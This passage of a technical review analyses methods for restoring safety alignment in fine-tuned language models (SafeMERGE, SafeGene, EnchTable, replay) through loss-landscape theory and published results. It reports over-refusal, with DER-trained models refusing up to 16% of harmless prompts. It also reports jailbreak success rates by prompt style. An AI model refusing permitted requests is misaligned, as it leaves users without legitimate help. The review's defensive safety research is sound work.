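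One possible explanation is that networks behave almost linearly near their starting point, so the effects of small changes add up. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this by replacing fine-tuned image models with their linear approximations. The merged models became noticeably less accurate, so linearity cannot be the whole explanation. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that addition can work in a nonlinear transformer, the type of network behind language models, if the tasks are unrelated or aligned. The proof covers simple yes-or-no classification tasks, and its guarantee for addition does not extend to tasks that contradict each other. That gap is worrying if a task trains the model to comply while the safety data train it to refuse.

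Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, show how often adding weight changes together can fail. They made thousands of random changes to a model's weights and kept the versions that did best on each of seven tasks. They averaged the best version for one task with the best version for another. Over 525 trials on five models, the average beat the original model on both tasks only 26.9% of the time, and did worse on at least one task 57.9% of the time. Choosing pairs more carefully and testing the merges first raised the success rate to 53.1%. Starting from the same model therefore does not guarantee a successful merge, though merges of properly trained adapters may do better, because the gains from random changes are small and partly luck.

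### What "barely interact" means

A second-order expansion makes the third premise precise. Let $L_s$ be the safety loss, which is low when the model reliably gives safe answers to harmful prompts. Let $\theta_0$ be the chat model, $g$ the gradient of $L_s$ there, and $H$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. Suppose SafeMERGE blends every matrix, so that the total update is $\alpha\Delta_f + (1-\alpha)\Delta_s$, with $\Delta_f$ from the task and $\Delta_s$ from the reference. Then

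$$
\begin{aligned}
L_s(\theta_{\text{merged}}) \approx L_s(\theta_0)
&+ \underbrace{\alpha\, g^\top\Delta_f + \tfrac12\alpha^2\,\Delta_f^\top H\Delta_f}_{\text{task update alone}}\\
&+ \underbrace{(1-\alpha)\, g^\top\Delta_s + \tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\,\Delta_s^\top H\Delta_s}_{\text{reference alone}}\\
&+ \underbrace{\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Delta_f^\top H\Delta_s}_{\text{interaction}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the last term contains both updates. If it is positive, the two updates together make the model less safe than their separate effects would suggest. If it is negative, the reference counteracts some of the task's damage. Reusing the reference relies on this term being small or negative for every task a developer might choose.

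Two updates at right angles can still interact, because $H$ sits between them. Take a model with two weights and let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta_s=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \alpha=0.8.$$

Task A has the update $(1,0)$ and task B has $(-1,0)$. Both are perpendicular to the safety update, but the interaction is $+0.16$ for A and $-0.16$ for B. The table shows how far the safety loss exceeds the chat model's after the merge and after a simpler repair that multiplies the task update by 0.8 and adds no reference.

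| Chat model's safety gradient | Task | Shrinking only | Merging with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g=(0,0)$ | A | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| $g=(0,0)$ | B | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| $g=(0,-2)$ | A | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| $g=(0,-2)$ | B | 0.64 | 0.12 |

In the first two rows, the chat model is already at a minimum of the safety loss. The reference alone can only raise the loss, so it helps only if the interaction is negative and large enough to outweigh that increase. In the last two rows, the chat model can still become safer. The reference alone lowers the loss by 0.36 for both tasks, which outweighs the unfavourable interaction for A.

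This suggests that a reference may be reusable mainly because it makes the chat model itself safer. Djuhera and colleagues' results are consistent with that. After fine-tuning on GSM8K and merging, Qwen-2 gave less than half as many unsafe answers on DirectHarm as the original chat model. If the chat model had been at a minimum of the safety loss, no small update could have lowered that loss further. A harmfulness score is not the same as a loss, but the difference between the two models' scores is large. This explanation also implies that reuse may be harder for chat models with very thorough safety training, because the reference can improve their general safety less.

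Even with zero interaction, the repair could fall short because the task could do more damage than the reference can offset. Springer and colleagues, who rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 after LoRA fine-tuning, found that damage varied widely between tasks and models. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 2.07 after training on SAMSum and to 3.63 after training on 100 GSM8K examples, but neither dataset raised Llama-3.2-3B's score. A correction that is strong enough for one task model may therefore be too weak for another.

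The sign of a task update matters too. *ASCENT* (2026) separates task updates into parts that help safety and parts that harm it, even along directions closely tied to safety, and penalises only the harmful parts. SafeMERGE's cosine test ignores sign, so it cannot tell the two apart. Its selective merging also complicates the formula, because the task update stays at full strength in any unmerged matrix and can still interact with reference updates elsewhere in the network.

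### The cost to the task

The merged model also has to keep what it learned from the task. Let $L_t$ be the task loss and $H_t$ its Hessian at the task model. Merging moves the weights away from the task model by $(1-\alpha)(\Delta_s-\Delta_f)$. If fine-tuning reached a minimum of the task loss, the gradient there is zero and

$$L_t(\theta_{\text{merged}})-L_t(\theta_{\text{task}})\approx \tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2(\Delta_s-\Delta_f)^\top H_t(\Delta_s-\Delta_f).$$

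*Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) uses the same kind of expansion around each task's own solution. The corresponding condition for reusing one safety update is that this quantity stays small for every task. *USA* (2026) shows that it can become large when the move is long or when the task loss curves steeply in the direction of the move.

The formula helps explain why a small share of the reference can improve safety with little harm to the task. The first-order safety benefit grows in proportion to the reference's share, $1-\alpha$, while the harm to the task grows with the square of that share. Raising the share from 20% to 40% doubles the benefit but quadruples the harm. This fits Djuhera and colleagues' finding that the best shares were between 10% and 40%.

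There are two reasons for caution. Fine-tuning usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, so the increase in task loss also has a first-order term. And *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) argues that safety training can push weights in directions that general abilities also need. Where that happens, $H_t$ is large in the direction of the merge, and adding even a small share of the reference could raise the task loss substantially.

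### When the approximation fails

Both formulas leave out terms that grow with the cube of the update's size, so they become unreliable after long training or with high learning rates. The curvature also changes as the weights move. Guo and colleagues estimated it before and after fine-tuning a chat model on 100 harmless examples. In one matrix of the last layer, the sharpest curvature became 11.2 times as large for safety and 1.2 times as large for answering science questions. SafeMERGE's adapters do not change that type of matrix, so the effect may be smaller for them, but the result shows that measurements taken on the original chat model can go out of date quickly.

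A random update to a model with billions of weights would almost certainly miss a few safety-sensitive directions, and Springer and colleagues prove that the expected damage from such an update shrinks as the number of weights grows. Real task updates are not random, so this result offers little reassurance. The researchers also tried to predict damage from the overlap between an update and the sensitive directions. Their score separated most of the dangerous datasets from safe ones after full fine-tuning, but was much less reliable for LoRA, the format SafeMERGE uses.

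There is a way to measure the interaction without relying on the approximation. For any two updates $u$ and $v$, Ji and colleagues define it as

$$I(u,v)=L(\theta_0+u+v)-L(\theta_0+u)-L(\theta_0+v)+L(\theta_0).$$

This is exact for updates of any size. With $u=\alpha\Delta_f$ and $v=(1-\alpha)\Delta_s$, a developer would need the safety loss of only four models: the chat model, the chat model with each scaled update, and the merged model. A new task would require measuring only two new models, since the other two stay the same.

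### The dispute over a separate safety subspace

The case for a small interaction would be stronger if safety occupied its own region of the weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a region in five Llama and Qwen models. They used the difference between each chat model and its base model to find the main directions of safety training, as Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE do. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful data, and used those directions to filter the resulting updates.

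In Qwen-2.5-3B trained on the mixture, filtering did not both remove harmful behaviour and keep most of the mathematical ability, which it should have done if the directions were specific to safety. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 61% | 1.47 |
| Fine-tuned on the mixture | 73% | 1.99 |
| Filtered using half of the alignment directions | 65% | 1.69 |
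| Filtered using random directions | 64% | 1.57 |

Using the alignment directions as a filter removed about 58% of the added harmfulness, but also two-thirds of the gain in mathematics. Filtering with random directions worked about as well. In a separate comparison, the main directions of the harmful updates overlapped more with those of the mathematics updates than with those of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are directions of general learning, along which any change strongly affects behaviour.

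Li and Kim's result that removing 1.3% of the units destroys refusal does not necessarily contradict this, because removing units shows which parts of the network refusal needs, whereas comparing updates shows where training moves the weights. A small set of units could be essential for refusal even if mathematics and safety training both change many of the same weights. Guo and colleagues also find that curvature is more concentrated for safety than for science questions, with 49% of the measured total in the leading directions, compared with 27%. This is evidence for a compact mechanism, which can still share weights with other abilities.

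*LSSF* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that different models share a low-rank safety subspace. One step assumes that the part of safety training that suppresses general abilities does not affect safety and so drops out of the main directions. That step assumes much of the separation that Ponkshe and colleagues dispute, so the argument cannot settle the question.

Reuse can work without a separate safety subspace, but it needs a favourable interaction between the safety and task updates. Overlap makes it harder to assume that this interaction is negligible, but overlap alone does not show whether it is positive or negative. Ponkshe and colleagues used only mathematics as their useful task, so their results do not show how much the interaction varies between tasks.

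### The narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the shape of the safety loss more directly in *AsFT*. They moved a chat model's weights along two directions and measured how far they could move before the model became unsafe. One was the alignment direction, which is the difference between the chat and base models' weights, and the other was a direction produced by harmful fine-tuning.

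| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this shape a narrow safety basin, a valley that is long in one direction and has steep walls close by in another. To keep models inside it, their method, AsFT, penalises the part of the task update perpendicular to the alignment direction. On GSM8K with 10% harmful data mixed in, AsFT reduced the harmfulness score from 56.0% to 14.4% and slightly raised accuracy. Penalising movement along the alignment direction instead did not improve safety. This comparison is good evidence that direction matters, although most of the experiments included harmful data. When Yang and colleagues trained on clean news-classification data, the harmfulness score after ordinary fine-tuning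 was only 2.4%, so there was little damage to prevent.

They also report that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006 compared with 0.0085 for random directions. This is less convincing because the figure for random directions is surprisingly high. Two independent random directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine of about 0.0002.

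Suppose a task update has pushed the model out of the basin and a merge has to bring it back. Shrinking the update to 80% is enough only if it moved the model no more than 1.25 times the tolerated distance, and shrinking it to 60% works up to 1.67 times. Beyond that, the reference has to move the model back toward the basin. A reference that moves weights only along the alignment direction would leave the model outside, because that direction runs parallel to the basin's edge. The basin therefore explains why a safety update can be harmless to add, but not why it would repair every task model.

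Yang and colleagues treat movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous, while Springer and colleagues treat movement perpendicular to the sensitive directions as safe. These claims are compatible because the alignment direction need not be a sensitive one. The alignment direction is the direction in which safety training moved the weights, and the sensitive directions are those in which a small further change does the most damage. Training can move the weights a long way in a direction where the safety loss is nearly flat.

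### Harms that take expertise to recognise

The theory mostly concerns requests that are obviously harmful, such as requests for malware. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using such prompts, and Li and Kim tested their hypothesis on similar ones. Other harms take specialist knowledge to recognize. A question about changing a mobile network's message filters may look like routine maintenance even if the change would let outsiders track subscribers. A drug dose may be safe for most patients but dangerous for someone taking a second drug.

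Recognising harm and refusing to help also appear to be separate steps. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful internally after a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. Fine-tuning may also suppress refusal while leaving recognition intact. If so, a general reference could restore refusals for specialist harms that the chat model already recognised, but the theory doesn't explain how that reference could teach the model to recognise new ones.

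Li and Kim assume that a model able to fulfil a harmful request has the knowledge it needs, but a model may know how to change a network filter without knowing who could exploit the change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) finds that much of alignment is superficial and transferable, but that the rest involves reasoning and using context. Specialist judgement probably depends more on this second part. The safe response is also sometimes not a refusal. For example, a pharmacist who asks about a dose needs the correct number and a warning about interactions.

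Tests on specialist harms should therefore include the original chat model. If the chat model refuses a request and the merged model does not, the repair failed. If the chat model does not refuse it either, the problem may lie in the general safety data or the chat model's own knowledge, and a perfect repair would not have helped.

### Evidence that would count against the theory

The most direct test would measure the exact interaction for one reference and many tasks. Large positive values for some tasks would contradict the third premise even if the average were close to zero, because a developer needs the reference to work on whatever task comes next. DualSelect, a method for choosing safety data, gives some reason to expect variation, since it found that different tasks conflict with different safety examples.

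If the simpler merge with the unmodified chat model repaired the task models equally well, successful reuse would not show that the safety update transfers between tasks.

Researchers could also compare a shared reference with Zhang and colleagues' approach of training each damaged model on the same safety example. If individual training worked much better for the same loss in task performance, the damage probably differs from task to task in ways that a fixed update cannot correct. Failures that appear only after long fine-tuning would be weaker evidence against the premises, because the second-order approximation is inaccurate there anyway. A developer would still need a different repair for those models.

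## Experiments that reuse one safety model across several tasks

Researchers have repaired several task models with the same safety component and scored the results, but nobody seems to have measured the exact interaction between one reference and a range of task updates. Two signs of success are low harmfulness scores and similar scores across the repaired models. Fine-tuning damages some task models far more than others, so if one correction suits them all, they should be about equally safe after repair, regardless of the initial damage.

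### SafeMERGE on mathematics and medicine

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned each of four chat models on GSM8K and, separately, on PubMedQA. For each chat model, they then repaired both fine-tuned versions with a task-agnostic reference. The table gives task accuracy and the harmfulness score on DirectHarm.

| Chat model | Task | Accuracy, task model | Accuracy, merged | Harmfulness, chat model | Harmfulness, task model | Harmfulness, merged |
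|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 27.4% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| | PubMedQA | 72.6% | 72.2% | 5.0% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 78.2% | 78.5% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| | PubMedQA | 78.8% | 79.0% | 11.3% | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | GSM8K | 70.1% | 72.9% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
| | PubMedQA | 79.6% | 80.3% | 18.2% | 26.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% |
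| | PubMedQA | 78.8% | 79.5% | 14.2% | 20.2% | 11.1% |

Merging reduced every harmfulness score to between 7.5% and 11.1%. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points, and it rose in six of the eight cases. For each chat model, the two merged task models had harmfulness scores within a point of each other. On Llama-2, fine-tuning on GSM8K had raised harmfulness much more than fine-tuning on PubMedQA, yet the merged models scored 7.5% and 8.1%.

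One would expect this pattern if a single reference suits both tasks. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Apart from one held-out check, the researchers tuned their settings on these same prompts, and tuning every model toward a low score would also bring the scores together. They did find similar improvements on three telecoms datasets, where they reused most of their settings.

Three of the four chat models were safer after fine-tuning on GSM8K and merging than they were originally, but Llama-2 was less safe. It gave unsafe answers to 30 of the 400 DirectHarm requests, compared with 20 before fine-tuning, and its HEx-PHI score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. Llama-2 was the safest of the four to begin with, so this fits the second-order argument that a reference helps less when the chat model has little room to improve.

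Djuhera and colleagues ran four other defences on the same eight task models. One mixes 2,500 safety examples into the task data. Another is a variant of RESTA that merges the task model with the unmodified chat model. The other two are RESTA itself and Safe LoRA. Averaging over all eight models gives these figures:

| Version | Task accuracy | DirectHarm | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 60.7% | 12.2% | 8.7% |
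| Task model, no defence | 70.3% | 23.2% | 14.3% |
| Safety data mixed into training | 70.3% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| RESTA | 62.4% | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| Merge with the unmodified chat model | 67.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 71.0% | 16.4% | 10.8% |
| SafeMERGE | 71.0% | 8.9% | 6.9% |

RESTA lost about four-fifths of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added. Safe LoRA kept the accuracy but left the models less safe than the original chat models. Mixing in safety data came closest to SafeMERGE, tying with it on DirectHarm for Llama-2 with GSM8K and doing worse in the other seven cases.

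One of the mixing results casts doubt on the precision of all these numbers. Llama-2's harm score was 12.5% after ordinary training on PubMedQA and 26.0% when the training data included 100 safety examples. A hundred refusals seem unlikely to double the harm. More likely, scores vary considerably by chance between training runs, and Djuhera and colleagues report only one score per condition, with no spread over repeated runs.

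They also checked for side effects with IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After merging, both scores were within half a point of the original chat models' scores. The MMLU result means little for Llama-2, because its chat model scored 23.6% before any fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Neither test measures over-refusal, which matters most for the three chat models that became safer than they originally were.

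### SafeGene: one adapter for four tasks

Wang and colleagues make reuse the main aim of SafeGene and test it on more tasks. SafeMERGE's reference is an undamaged chat model that has been made safer, whereas SafeGene's safety component is trained to repair a damaged model.

To get the damaged model, they fine-tune a copy of the chat model on 320 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. They then freeze the damaged copy, attach a LoRA adapter to every layer, and train only the adapter to make the copy behave like the original chat model again. The training minimises

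$$L = L_{\text{safe}} + L_{\text{match}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{benign}}.$$

$L_{\text{safe}}$ is the error on safe answers to harmful prompts. $L_{\text{match}}$ grows as the repaired copy's next-token probabilities on those prompts move away from the chat model's. $L_{\text{benign}}$ is the error on harmless examples, and it penalizes an adapter that turns every answer into a refusal. This step does not use the downstream tasks.

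Some layers of the adapter contribute little to safety or interfere with ordinary answers, so the next step removes them. For each layer $\ell$, Wang and colleagues measure the average size of the activations on harmful prompts, $\mu^h_\ell$, and on harmless ones, $\mu^b_\ell$, and compute

$$c_\ell = \max\left(0,\; \mu^h_\ell - \gamma\,\mu^b_\ell\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much a response to harmless prompts counts against a layer. They keep the 70% of layers with the highest $c_\ell$. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, this worked better than keeping every layer, and it gave a lower ASR than keeping the same share at random.

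To repair a task model, they add the remaining updates to its weights:

$$W_\ell^{\text{repaired}} = W_\ell^{\text{task}} + a_\ell\,\Delta W_\ell^{\text{safe}}.$$

Each coefficient $a_\ell$ starts at 1. A short calibration then adjusts only the coefficients, using 64 harmful examples from the safety data and 64 harmless ones from the task. Penalties keep the coefficients close to 1 and push those that don't help toward 0. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so calibrating it for a new task requires learning about 20 coefficients. Unlike SafeMERGE, this method leaves the task update at full strength.

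Wang and colleagues made one adapter for each of five chat models and reused each adapter on four tasks: sorting news by topic (AG News), judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). The table shows ASR averaged over the four tasks and three lists of harmful prompts.

| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeGene |
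|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

The average fell by 11.48 points, from 39.91% to 28.44% (the small mismatch is due to rounding), but this combines repairing the damage from fine-tuning with making models safer than they were originally. Fine-tuning had barely damaged GLM-4-9B, so nearly all of its improvement was beyond its original safety level. Qwen3-1.7B was still four points worse than before fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B had the smallest fall, 4.37 points, but fine-tuning had made it only 3.5 points worse, so SafeGene undid the damage and added a little extra safety.

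Average task accuracy barely changed, rising from 90.06% to 90.12%. That average includes one outlier, a 5.9-point gain for GLM-4-9B on AG News. Without it, accuracy fell slightly, by about a quarter of a point on average.

### How far to trust SafeGene's scores

An ASR above 30% is surprisingly high for chat models that haven't been fine-tuned yet, when the prompts openly ask for harm. The choice of judge probably explains much of it. Wang and colleagues used Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on BeaverTails, for their main results. They also used a newer general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-Flash, to judge 2,400 answers from the Qwen2.5-7B task models. It classified 80 answers as successful attacks after fine-tuning (3.3%) and 11 after the repair (0.5%). Beaver-dam's figures for the same models, on the full prompt lists, are 42.9% and 32.5%.

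SafeGene lowers the rate of harmful answers as measured by both judges, but the two judges' rates differ more than tenfold. If Beaver-dam flags many harmless answers from every model, its scores would stay well above zero even for a safe model, and differences between well-repaired models would be hard to see.

The choice of tasks may also distort the results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on several datasets and examined their replies to harmful prompts. After training on BoolQ or on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, models often answered a harmful request with a single word or letter. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. All four of SafeGene's tasks, including BoolQ, call for short labels. Beaver-dam may handle such replies differently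 from Llama Guard, but some of the apparent loss of safety could be a loss of the ability to write a normal answer. In that case, some of the apparent repair would be the return of that ability.

### Reuse without any adjustment

SafeGene calibrates its adapter for each task, so the main results don't show how well a completely fixed component would do. Wang and colleagues tested this in an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, leaving every coefficient at 1 and measuring ASR on BeaverTails, where the original chat model scored 38.08%.

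| Task | Task model | Fixed coefficients | Calibrated coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 50.61% | 35.26% | 34.28% |
| SST2 | 56.43% | 36.35% | 34.85% |
| MNLI | 43.39% | 36.47% | 35.03% |
| BoolQ | 47.89% | 35.72% | 34.16% |
| Average | 49.58% | 35.95% | 34.58% |

The fixed adapter achieved 13.6 of the 15.0 points of improvement, or about 90%. The share was lowest for MNLI, at 83%, and highest for AG News, at 94%. The repair narrowed the spread among the four task models from 13 points to 1.2. Average accuracy was 90.4% with the fixed adapter, compared with 90.8% for the unrepaired task models, and calibration raised it to 91.0%.

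This is the most direct evidence that one safety update can serve several tasks without changes. But it comes from one chat model and one list of prompts, and that list has the same origin as the judge and the harmful examples used to damage the model. If the judge has a floor near 35%, that floor would also make the repaired models look more alike than they are and hide some of the benefit of calibration.

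### A second test of SafeMERGE

Wang and colleagues also ran SafeMERGE on their Qwen2.5-7B task models. They trained SafeMERGE's reference on the same 3,000 safety examples that SafeGene used and kept its default settings. In one respect, this is a fairer test of reuse than the original experiments, because nobody tuned the settings on the test prompts.

Averaged over BeaverTails and DirectRefusal, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 35.4% before fine-tuning and 47.46% after. SafeMERGE reduced it to 37.75%, undoing about four-fifths of the increase, without lowering average accuracy. The task models' ASRs ranged from 40.7% to 54.7% and the merged models' from 36.9% to 39.0%, so merging again brought the results closer together. SafeGene's average ASR was 33.84%.

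Djuhera and colleagues found that merging left Qwen-2.5 safer than the original chat model, but in this test it did not. The fine-tuning here was more aggressive, with adapters on all linear layers and a learning rate three times as high, and the tasks and judge were different. Methods also normally do better when their inventors test them, which applies equally to SafeGene's lead in this comparison.

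On the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, SafeMERGE reduced ASR from 54.8% to 42.0%, slightly below the chat model's 43.4%. SaLoRA, a method that protects safety during fine-tuning, has a lower published average of 41.2%, but that figure looks like an error because SaLoRA's scores on the four tasks average 46.4%. With the 46.4% average, SafeMERGE ranks second, behind SafeGene.

### EnchTable: scaling the correction to the task

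In *ENCHTABLE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) repaired three specialised versions of Llama-3-8B that other people had trained and published, for code, mathematics and medicine. They did not need the models' training data.

EnchTable gets its safety vector from a deliberately harmful copy of the chat model, as RESTA does. The difference is that it trains a linear approximation of the model, in which the output changes in proportion to the change in the weights. This should give a vector that interferes less with other updates when a developer adds them together. Wu and colleagues build the vector once for each model architecture and add it to layer $i$ of a task model as follows:

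$$\theta_i^{\text{repaired}} = \theta_i^{\text{task}} + \beta\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_{\text{task}}\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{safe}}\rVert}\,e^{-s_i}\,\Delta_{\text{safe},i}, \qquad \beta = 0.1.$$

The fraction scales the correction to a tenth of the length of the task update before the layer-by-layer adjustment, so the correction is larger when fine-tuning moved the weights further. The score $s_i$ measures how much the main directions of the safety and task updates overlap in layer $i$, and layers with more overlap get a weaker correction. The fraction and the score depend only on the weights, so EnchTable adapts to each task without training on any examples.

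The table compares the version that changes only feed-forward layers with two simpler repairs. "Unsafe" is the percentage of unsafe answers across four lists of harmful prompts. The ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model scored 3.0%.

| Version | Code, unsafe | Code, task score | Maths, unsafe | Maths, task score | Medicine, unsafe | Medicine, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | 80.2% | 67.4% | 47.1% | 59.7% | 8.3% | 73.7% |
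| RESTA | 2.0% | 61.6% | 4.2% | 44.3% | 23.3% | 61.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 4.8% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 56.9% |
| EnchTable | 1.9% | 64.4% | 0.6% | 59.6% | 0.2% | 73.8% |

As the RESTA row shows, the repair worked on the code and mathematics models but made the medical model almost three times as likely to give unsafe answers and lowered its score on medical questions by 12 points. A developer who had tested RESTA only on the first two models would have had no reason to expect this. Fine-tuning had harmed the medical model least, so a correction strong enough for the other two may have been too strong for it.

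In EnchTable's ablation on the code model, 80.6% of answers were unsafe without scaling, about the same as with no repair, and the task score did not change. The unscaled vector was apparently too small to have any effect. With scaling but an ordinary safety vector, 63.7% of answers were unsafe. With both scaling and EnchTable's own safety vector, the rate fell to 2.9% in the version that changes only attention layers. SafeGene's fixed adapter did well without scaling, but its four task models came from similar training runs with the same settings and number of examples. Published models vary much more in how far fine-tuning has moved their weights.

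The useful range of the strength $\beta$ is also fairly narrow. The code model's unsafe rate was lower than the ordinary chat model's only when $\beta$ was between about 0.10 and 0.14, and it rose again at higher strengths.

Wu and colleagues' results were less consistent in other tests. On a published coding model based on Qwen2.5, EnchTable reduced the unsafe rate from 32.4% to 5.4%, but RESTA did almost as well at 5.6%. On a published coding model based on Mistral, EnchTable reduced the rate from 64.8%, but only to 15.0%. On a Llama-3 model fine-tuned with LoRA, Safe LoRA had a lower unsafe rate than EnchTable (2.7% versus 5.1%) but slightly lower task performance.

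These experiments also included ten jailbreaks, which the SafeMERGE experiments left out. Prompts using slang, misspellings or role play often succeeded more than 40% of the time against the task models and less than 10% after the repair. Prompts that misrepresent the purpose of a request were harder to stop, succeeding over 80% of the time against the code and mathematics models and between 25% and 45% after the repair. None of the eleven evaluation datasets measures over-refusal.

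### Storing safety data instead of a model

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can also reuse earlier safety work by keeping a small set of safety examples and replaying them during every training run. Alssum and colleagues tested several methods of this kind on GSM8K, SST2 and a set of Python programming problems.

They began with the Llama-2 base model and did their own safety training on 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. For each task, they then replayed stored examples equal in number to 5% of the task data, or 250 for GSM8K and SST2 and 500 for code.

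The methods differ in how they use the stored examples. DER, the best overall, holds the model close to the safe model's original outputs on them. A-GEM checks whether the next training step would make the model worse on the stored examples. If so, it removes the conflicting part of the gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

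Refresh trains on the stored examples along with the task data. Before each step, it makes the model forget a little to stop it from memorising old material too closely. The table also includes MagMax, a merging method. For each weight, MagMax keeps the larger of the changes made by safety training and by the task.

| Method | GSM8K, ASR | GSM8K, accuracy | SST2, ASR | SST2, accuracy | Code, ASR | Code, solved |
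|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| MagMax (merging) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

All three replay methods kept ASR below 2% on every task, and MagMax did clearly worse. This doesn't show whether replay beats SafeMERGE, because MagMax, unlike SafeMERGE, has no separately trained reference and does not select layers. Fine-tuning on GSM8K also did far more damage here than in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, probably because the initial safety training here was much less extensive. No one seems to have compared DER and SafeMERGE on the same task models.

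Replay plausibly has an advantage over a reference made in advance, because it corrects the model during fine-tuning and can respond to whatever the task disturbs. But it also reduces task performance. With DER, the drop was 2.8 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on code.

Alssum and colleagues also ran tests in which 10% of the user's data was harmful. DER kept ASR between 1.7% and 5.9%, compared with 5.8% to 7.2% for simply mixing in safety examples. Reducing DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised its ASR on GSM8K from 2.3% to 3.5%.

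Models trained with DER in these runs also refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Learning without Forgetting stores no safety examples and instead keeps the model's internal states close to the safe model's on the user's own data. It refused at most 3.0% of the harmless prompts and kept ASR below 5%, but its ASR on GSM8K rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data. Much of DER's reliability may therefore come with over-refusal, and the same could be true of merged models that nobody has tested for it.

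### Two missing comparisons

There seems to be no published comparison between a shared reference and one trained separately for each task. A fair comparison would involve training a safety adapter on each task model, with the same examples and number of weights as the shared one, and measuring harmfulness at equal task accuracy. The closest existing evidence is SafeGene's calibration, whose benefit of 1.4 points suggests that little is lost by sharing. But calibration can only change the strength of the existing correction in each layer, so it can't show whether a task needs a correction in a different direction.

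Djuhera and colleagues also did not report a run of SafeMERGE with the reference's update $\Delta W_s$ set to zero, in which the merge would only shrink the task update. The reference's own contribution is therefore unknown. Their variant of RESTA merges with the chat model in every layer, so it shrinks parts of the update that SafeMERGE leaves unchanged. It averaged 14.1% on DirectHarm, compared with SafeMERGE's 8.9%, and lost more accuracy. On Llama-2 with PubMedQA, both methods scored 8.1%, but the RESTA variant was 7.7 points less accurate on the task.

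The existing numbers give a rough lower bound on the reference's contribution. Shrinking the task update moves a model back toward the chat model, so it presumably can't make the model much safer than the chat model was. Any improvement beyond that should come from the reference. By this measure, the reference contributed at least 10 points on Qwen-2, 3 to 4 points on Qwen-2.5, and 2 to 3 points on Llama-3.1, though the Llama-3.1 gain is small enough to be chance. The lower bound is zero for Llama-2 and for Wang and colleagues' test of SafeMERGE on Qwen2.5-7B, where the merged models stayed less safe than the chat model. In those two cases, shrinking alone could explain the whole repair.

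SafeGene and EnchTable avoid this problem because they add a safety update and leave the task update at full strength. Their results are better evidence that a shared safety update helps across tasks, but they can't show how much of SafeMERGE's success comes from such an update.

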